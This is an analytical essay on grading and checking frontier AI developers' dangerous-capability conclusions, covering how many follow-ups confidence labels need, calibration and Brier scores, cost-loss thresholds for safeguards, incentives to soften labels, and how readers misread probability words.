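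| Reversals found | Definitive (more than 98%) | Probable (more than 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 conclusions | 19 conclusions |
| One | 236 | 30 |
| Two | 313 | 40 |

These figures assume that all conclusions with the same label have the same chance of standing, and that the outcomes are independent, so one reversal doesn't make another more likely.

Even if conclusions last as often as their label implies, the label can easily fail the shortest test, which allows no reversals. If 99% of definitive conclusions last, the chance of seeing no reversal among 149 is only 22%. If 99.5% last, the label has a 79% chance of passing a test of 313 conclusions that allows up to two reversals. If 95% of probable conclusions last, that label has an 83% chance of passing a test of 59 conclusions that allows up to four reversals.

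It takes far fewer conclusions to show that developers were overconfident in their labels than to show that they were not. Suppose that definitive conclusions hold up only 90% of the time. The chance of finding three or more reversals among 40 of them would be 78%, compared with less than 5% if the label's 98% were accurate.

### Conclusions that share their errors

Conclusions about the same model are unlikely to be independent, because testers who prompt a model badly may underestimate it in biology, cybersecurity and AI research at once. Suppose a developer follows up five conclusions about each of 12 models, 60 in all, and outcomes for the same model have a correlation of 0.3 (an assumed figure). The correction for prompts written from the same template applies here too. It divides 60 by 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 27 independent conclusions. That is enough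 to test the 85% claim but far too few to test the 98% claim.

Laboratories also reuse their methods from one model to the next. If conclusions about different models from the same laboratory had a correlation of just 0.1, the 60 would count as about eight independent conclusions. At that correlation, no number of conclusions from one laboratory could count as more than ten independent ones, which is too few to pass even the test for "probable".

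These correlations are invented, but developers' reasoning suggests that the real ones are well above zero. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach its higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did worse on most tests, had not reached them either. The two models scored 169.12 and 167.93 on Anthropic's index of general capability, which is close. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests in chemistry and biology, and again relied on the finding that stronger models fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. If the finding about Opus 5.5 proved wrong, the argument for the two smaller models would be much weaker, though they might still lack the ability.

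The July 2026 finding that Claude Opus 5 fell short of CB-2 also depended on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5. The two models did about equally well on the automated tests, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. In one experiment, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early version of Opus 5 failed to do so in both of its attempts. But Anthropic had called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and if that finding was wrong, the one about Opus 5 could have been wrong too.

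Mowshowitz raised a related worry about Claude Mythos 5.2. He expects someone will eventually overcome the weaknesses that limit these models in biology, and he is not convinced Anthropic's method would catch the change in advance. If it doesn't, Anthropic could reach the same mistaken conclusion about several models in a row.

### How long would the tests take?

Nobody appears to publish a count of gradable conclusions, so this estimate uses lists of models and their system cards. *Anthropic's large language models*, on systems-analysis.ru, lists seven models released between December 2025 and June 2026, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one. Anthropic released at least six more by the end of November. It now publishes four main conclusions for each model, one of which rates alignment risk rather than capability. The other three, for 13 models, would give about 39 gradable conclusions a year.

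OpenAI released about 15 language models between December 2025 (*Update to GPT‑5 System Card*) and November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 System Card*), counting different sizes separately and leaving out specialised products, such as the image generator listed on its *Deployment safety* page. It usually assesses three abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, it graded three models on all three, which makes nine conclusions. Fifteen models would give up to 45 conclusions a year.

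Google's framework covers four kinds of risk, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If Google publishes three such reports a year, which is a guess, it would add another 12 conclusions, bringing the total for the three companies to roughly 100 a year.

Perhaps half of these conclusions would be impossible to check as currently worded. For the three GPT-5.6 models, only OpenAI's statement that none of them reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement could prove false. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote only that it was "treating" them as highly capable. Graded labels would turn those six findings, one for each model in each domain, into claims that could also prove false.

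Few conclusions would earn the top label. Firm positive findings are rare. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the first at that level, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports two more, for the GPT-6.2 models. Firm negative findings are probably limited to models far below a threshold. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that the model "does not have a plausible chance" of reaching High in self-improvement, a finding that might qualify.

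Suppose 10 of every 100 conclusions are definitive, 40 are probable and 50 are possible. The table shows how long it would take to collect enough conclusions if none is reversed. The rows with overlap use the factor of 2.2 from the 12-model example. All the times exclude the six-month wait before the last conclusion is due for checking.

| Test | Conclusions needed | All developers (100 a year) | One developer (40 a year) |
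|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive, independent | 149 | 15 years | 37 years |
| Definitive, with overlap | 328 | 33 years | 82 years |
| Probable, independent | 19 | 6 months | 14 months |
| Probable, with overlap | 42 | 13 months | 2.6 years |

So developers could test "probable" fairly soon if they pooled their results, but they could not confirm the 98% claimed for "definitive" within any useful time. It would be sensible to claim less. If "definitive" meant only a 95% chance of confirmation, 59 confirmations in a row would be enough, and developers could collect these in about six years by pooling results, if the outcomes were independent. They could raise the figure later if the record justified it.

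### One developer's record or everyone's?

Pooling conclusions across developers saves time, but it can hide one developer's poor record. Suppose two developers each publish 50 probable conclusions, and 49 of the first developer's are later confirmed but only 38 of the second's. The pooled rate is 87%, which looks acceptable for a label that means a more than 85% chance of confirmation. But the second developer's rate is 76%, and someone deciding whether to trust its next conclusion would want to know that.

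Pooling also doesn't make the errors independent. Reed and colleagues found versions of the Virology Capabilities Test in all three of the company reports they compared. If high scores on that test are weaker evidence of skill in real laboratory work than people think, every company that relies on it could make the same mistake.

It is probably best to use the pooled record to test the labels and each developer's own record to look for signs of overconfidence. Even three reversals among a developer's first 20 definitive conclusions would be a strong warning, because the chance of three or more would be less than 1% if the outcomes were independent and the true confirmation rate were 98%.

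### What the record should contain

Anyone who checks a conclusion six months later needs to know exactly what the developer claimed. The example below uses Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but the label and probability are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Opus 5.5 does not cross the threshold for automated AI research, as defined in August 2026 |
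| Label | Absent: probable |
| Probability | 90% |
| Date | September 2026 |
| Model version | Identifier for the exact weights, plus the settings and safeguards used in testing |
| Falsifying result | A sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress due to AI, or evidence that the model could replace its researchers |
| Follow-up date | March 2027 |
| Outcome | Stood, reversed or unresolved, with the reason |

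The model scored 55.8% on Anthropic's internal test of past engineering problems, well below the company's 85% mark. A later score above that mark would not by itself reverse the conclusion, so the record should list such scores as warnings, separate from results that show the conclusion was wrong.

The claim needs a definition tied to a specific date because developers keep changing their thresholds. In August 2026 Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Google DeepMind published four versions of its safety framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

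A record of a conclusion also needs to identify the variant tested, because a model's name isn't precise enough. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants with different safeguards. One early variant, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. A record that gave only the name GPT-6.2 Astra would make one of these findings look wrong. The report also gives the dates when SecureBio received the variants and delivered its findings, so a reader can match each finding to a variant.

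A model's settings can matter as much as its safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as highly capable in cybersecurity because of its results at very high reasoning effort, but released it at low reasoning effort. A retest at the released setting could give a lower score without contradicting the original assessment.

Much of this information belongs in system cards anyway. The STREAM checklist that Reed and colleagues used includes falsification conditions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and predictions about performance in the near future, which would provide more claims to check. A follow-up record would add the probability, the follow-up date and the outcome. It should also list the earlier conclusions each finding depends on, as the Sonnet 5.5 finding depends on the one about Opus 5.5, so that a statistician can estimate how much the errors overlap.

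An independent body should choose which conclusions to re-examine before anyone has seen a new result. Otherwise the record would have the same bias as gene-variant databases, in which laboratories recheck only some classifications. If there were 100 conclusions a year, ten of them definitive and 40 probable, the body could choose all the definitive ones and 20 of the probable ones at random. It should make the random selection after publication, so that developers can't take extra care over the conclusions they know will be checked.

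Every sampled conclusion should stay in the count, even if nobody manages to settle it. Suppose 27 of the 30 stand, one is reversed and two remain unresolved. The success rate is then between 90% and 97%, depending on how the two unresolved conclusions would have turned out. Leaving those two out would give a single figure of 96% and hide the uncertainty.

### A number for "possible"

The 1999 criteria gave "possible" no figure, so the AI scheme has to supply one before anyone can test the label.

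The other labels suggest limits for "possible". If a capability is more than 85% likely to be present, the evidence will usually justify "present: probable", and if it is less than 15% likely, "absent: probable". That leaves 15% to 85% for "possible". But this range is so wide that almost any result would fit it, a problem it shares with category 4 in breast imaging.

The range can be narrowed because the draft rules require a team to name the more likely conclusion when both presence and absence are possible. That conclusion could have a range of 50% to 85%. The opposite conclusion would then have a range of 15% to 50%, and the record should leave it out because counting both would count the same evidence twice. If a team publishes only one "possible" label but thinks the opposite conclusion is more likely, the record should enter the opposite conclusion instead.

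Even the narrower range would take some time to test. If 26 of 40 "possible" conclusions held up, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 50% to 78%, which barely fits within that range. At 50 "possible" conclusions a year, the pooled record would supply 40 within ten months, if outside teams could settle them all.

### What overconfidence would look like

A calibration table groups conclusions by their stated probability and compares that probability with how often they stood. In this invented record, one developer has followed up 100 conclusions:

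| Label | Stated probability | Conclusions | Stood | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive | 99% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Probable | 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Possible | 65% | 40 | 26 | 65% |

The labels are in the right order, since definitive conclusions held up more often than probable ones, and probable ones more often than possible ones. But the developer was overconfident about both the definitive and probable labels. Either result alone could be bad luck. If the true confirmation rates were 98% for definitive conclusions and 85% for probable ones, the chances of so many reversals would be about 6% and 7%. Both results together would be much less likely, unless the same mistake caused the reversals in both groups.

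The Brier score sums up such a record in one number. It is the average squared difference between each conclusion's stated probability (as a fraction) and its outcome, which is 1 if the conclusion stood and 0 if it was reversed. Lower scores are better. Misplaced certainty raises the score sharply, since a conclusion given 99% adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squares if it stands but 0.98 if it is reversed.

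The developer in the table has a Brier score of 0.195. If it had used the same labels but stated the actual confirmation rates, it would have scored 0.184. Someone who ignored the evidence about individual models and gave every conclusion the overall rate of 74% would have scored 0.192. So this developer's evaluations separated stronger conclusions from weaker ones, but its overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

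These differences are small, and with only 100 conclusions, chance could easily reverse them. The calibration table is also more useful for finding the cause, because it shows which labels were too confident. The Brier score alone can't distinguish an overconfident developer from one whose models were harder to judge.

Both measures also need a point estimate for each conclusion, since "more than 98%" could mean 98.1% or 99.9%. The record therefore has separate fields for the label and the probability.

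A developer could improve its score by adding easy conclusions, without judging difficult cases any better. If the developer in the table also published 100 findings that small models lacked advanced abilities, gave each a 99% chance and was right every time, its Brier score would fall by half, to 0.097. Anyone comparing developers should therefore score models near a threshold separately from those far below it.

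## Should the label decide which safeguards a model gets?

A label shows how likely a conclusion is to hold up, but a developer choosing safeguards also has to consider their cost and what could happen without them. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such choices. Suppose safeguards cost C and would avert a loss L if the model has the dangerous capability, which has probability p. Going without safeguards then means an expected loss of p × L. The safeguards are worth applying when that loss is greater than C, which is when p is greater than C/L.

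Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage bad weather would otherwise do. A forecast user should take it whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%. If the damage would be fifty times the cost, a 2% chance is enough.

Physicians reason in much the same way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's formal version, which compares the expected results of treating and not treating. The threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. For safeguards, the harm is C and the net benefit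 is L − C, so the threshold is again C/L.

The table applies the rule to the draft labels, using two invented ratios and treating the chance of later confirmation as the chance that the conclusion is true. The cheap safeguard might be automated monitoring, and the costly one a long delay to the release.

| Label | Chance that the capability is present | Cheap safeguard (C/L = 2%) | Costly safeguard (C/L = 50%) |
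|---|---|---|---|
| Present: definitive | More than 98% | Yes | Yes |
| Present: probable | More than 85% | Yes | Yes |
| Possible, presence more likely | 50–85% | Yes | Yes |
| Possible, absence more likely | 15–50% | Yes | No |
| Absent: probable | Less than 15% | Yes, unless below 2% | No |
| Absent: definitive | Less than 2% | No | No |

A "possible" finding can justify full safeguards, and the same label can justify one safeguard but not another. A policy that attached a fixed set of safeguards to each label would therefore get some cases wrong.

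### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles, from 2% to 4%.

The cost must also include the harm to legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions the model refuses to answer. If that harm were nine times the developer's own costs, the total would be ten times higher and the threshold would rise from 2% to 20%.

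The loss is harder to estimate than the cost, because a model can have a dangerous capability that nobody ever uses. Suppose a model with the capability and no safeguards had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a catastrophe that cost $100 billion. The expected loss would be $100 million, so safeguards costing $2 million would be worth applying if there were at least a 2% chance that the model had the capability. If the one-in-a-thousand estimate were ten times too high, the threshold would be 20%, and better capability tests would not correct that error.

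A developer bears much of the cost of its safeguards, while most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people. If the right threshold for society were 2%, a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the loss and considered only its own interests would set its threshold at 20%.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers already apply safeguards before they are sure a model is dangerous. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the product as High capability in biology and chemistry. High meant that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a High model until safeguards have sufficiently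 reduced the risk.

The evidence was mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio, while an earlier model, o3, had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but it still made mistakes that could set back someone with some experience by months.

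OpenAI argued that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could move a model past it. Under the draft rules, this evidence would probably be graded "present: possible". The decision would be reasonable even if OpenAI thought the capability unlikely, as long as the potential loss was many times the cost of the safeguards. OpenAI published neither a probability nor a cost, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

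OpenAI then made this its usual approach. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI justified the same treatment in almost the same words. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December the company was assuming its new models could pose a High risk. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it wrote that it was applying the principle it had used for biology the year before. Anthropic similarly gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them.

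### When a precaution reads like a finding

The day after ChatGPT Agent launched, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, that the High category "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Further down, the article quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who said the company couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Barak's two statements are consistent under the C/L rule, but someone who read only the headline would think OpenAI had demonstrated the ability. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was also firmer than the article's first sentence, which said only that the model "might" raise the risk.

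This confusion makes it harder for the public to recognize a real finding. If a controlled trial later showed that novices could make a pathogen with a model's help, OpenAI would put that model in the same category it had already given ChatGPT Agent, even though the evidence would be far stronger.

Reasonable precautions can also look like mistakes in hindsight. If a developer applies safeguards to fifty models that each have a 2% chance of some dangerous capability, about 49 of them will turn out not to have it. The rule would be working as expected, but anyone who took each safeguard as a finding that the model had the capability would conclude that the developer was almost always wrong.

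People may then stop responding to warnings. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate to the weather rule, the chance that someone who receives a warning acts on it. If half the recipients act, a correct warning prevents only about half the loss it could have. A developer can apply its own safeguards whatever the public thinks, but it needs governments and suppliers of laboratory materials to take a real finding seriously.

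### Reasons to shade a label

A developer may soften a label to avoid paying for the safeguards that a firmer one requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's policy, explains that a High rating in biology requires security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in AI self-improvement requires only the security controls. Developers are therefore probably more tempted to soften a rating in biology.

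The law may add to this temptation, because a developer that avoids labels that trigger commitments has fewer commitments to violate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation.

Stelling and colleagues also found few written safeguards against such pressure. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, and the median total was 18%. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores cover only what companies put in writing, and some may do better in practice.

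If safeguards are worth applying at a 2% chance, a developer gains nothing by softening "present: probable" to "present: possible", because both call for the same safeguards. The developer would instead have an incentive to claim "absent: definitive", the only label that by itself allows it to omit them. That label would also take the longest to test.

Developers can also gain from overstating a danger. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT Agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". The decision to add safeguards may well deserve the praise. But if developers get credit for the category itself, they have a reason to choose a high one, especially once they have put the safeguards in place. Follow-up would discourage this only if the developer had made a claim that could turn out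 to be wrong, such as "present: probable".

Even an accurate label can mislead readers who don't distinguish it from the adjacent one. Harrison and Rehm report that many clinicians treat "likely pathogenic" gene variants the same way as "pathogenic" ones, so a later downgrade often surprises them. Treating "absent: probable" as "absent: definitive" would be more dangerous, because the chance that the capability is present can be almost 15% under the first label but must be below 2% under the second.

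### How people read probability words

Psychologists have tested how readers interpret such words in reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC gives each term an official probability range. For example, "very likely" means more than 90%, and "very unlikely" means less than 10%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences, most taken directly from an IPCC report, and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the table of official ranges. The other two groups saw a range printed beside each probability term, the official range for one group and a narrower range for the other.

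A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, 53% of best estimates were outside the official range, compared with 41% among those who saw them. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% in the first group and 17% in the second, which was still too high. Being able to open the table helped only slightly.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study in many countries, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people again read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their readings closer to the official meaning.

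Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the vocabulary of American intelligence agencies. They randomly assigned 924 people to see the words alone, with a range in brackets, with a link to a table, or with a range that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word. The average overlap between people's ranges and the official ones was 66% with brackets and 32% with words alone. The other two formats helped much less than brackets.

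In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected that this measure penalised people for being precise. Someone who read "likely" as 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range lies within the official 55–80%. When they rescored the data without the penalty, agreement rose, but brackets still worked best, with 82% agreement compared with about 60% for the table or the mouse-over and 51% for words alone.

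None of these experiments used the 1999 labels, and the participants were mostly members of the public rather than officials who read system cards. But "probable" is particularly open to misreading, because in the American intelligence standard it is a synonym for "likely" (55–80%), while in the 1999 criteria it means a chance of more than 85%. An official trained on the first definition would underestimate the confidence of a developer that used the second.

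### Printing the number

The easiest remedy is to print the number wherever the label appears, as in "absent: probable (90%)". Defining the labels once in an appendix would not be enough. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which participants opened the link to the official ranges only about one time in eight.

The main objection is that numbers suggest a precision the evidence lacks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) raise it about numerical risk scores in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warning that such scores can also hide uncertainty. The objection is particularly strong for AI evaluations, because no developer yet has a record showing that the conclusions it rates 90% likely are confirmed 90% of the time. Budescu and colleagues also note that the IPCC chose words partly because its scientists could disagree considerably about the probabilities.

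When a report leaves out the number, readers supply their own, and these vary widely. A range is a better way to show that the evidence is weak. Budescu and colleagues recommend a wide range where the evidence is poor and a narrower one where it is good. When the printed ranges were narrower, their volunteers' own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 percentage points to 11.

Many decisions also don't need a precise number. If 2% is enough to justify a safeguard, it makes no difference whether the chance is 30% or 60%. The objection is most serious near the threshold, since evaluators probably can't tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance. If both seem equally plausible, the average is 2.5%, and the developer should keep the safeguard.

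### Who should assign the label?

A second remedy is to separate the evaluators' label from the decision about safeguards, so that a company can be as cautious as it likes without changing the description of the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders already reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The evaluators could publish their label and probability first, and the leadership could then publish its decision and its reasons. For ChatGPT Agent, the result might have been "High capability in biology: possible; High safeguards applied as a precaution".

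This would not remove the pressure on evaluators, who would still work for the company that pays for the safeguards. Outside assessors who assigned the labels instead might not be fully independent either. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on earlier audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of negative results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating assessors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

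Outsiders also depend on the access they get. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the product apparently began to answer after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and calculations. It scored below o3 on two sets of questions, so a label based on those scores alone could have been too reassuring. Outsiders can't easily check the safeguards that follow from a label either. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the launch, called any claim by OpenAI that it had met its own High security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

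Few organisations have the skills and computing power for this work, so they could not label all of the roughly 100 conclusions that the largest developers might publish each year. They should probably start with any "absent" label that a developer wants to use to justify removing or omitting a safeguard. A mistake there could leave a dangerous model unprotected, whereas a mistaken "present" label mostly wastes money and inconveniences users. Outsiders could also grade a random sample of the other conclusions without seeing the developer's labels, which would show whether those labels were biased in either direction.
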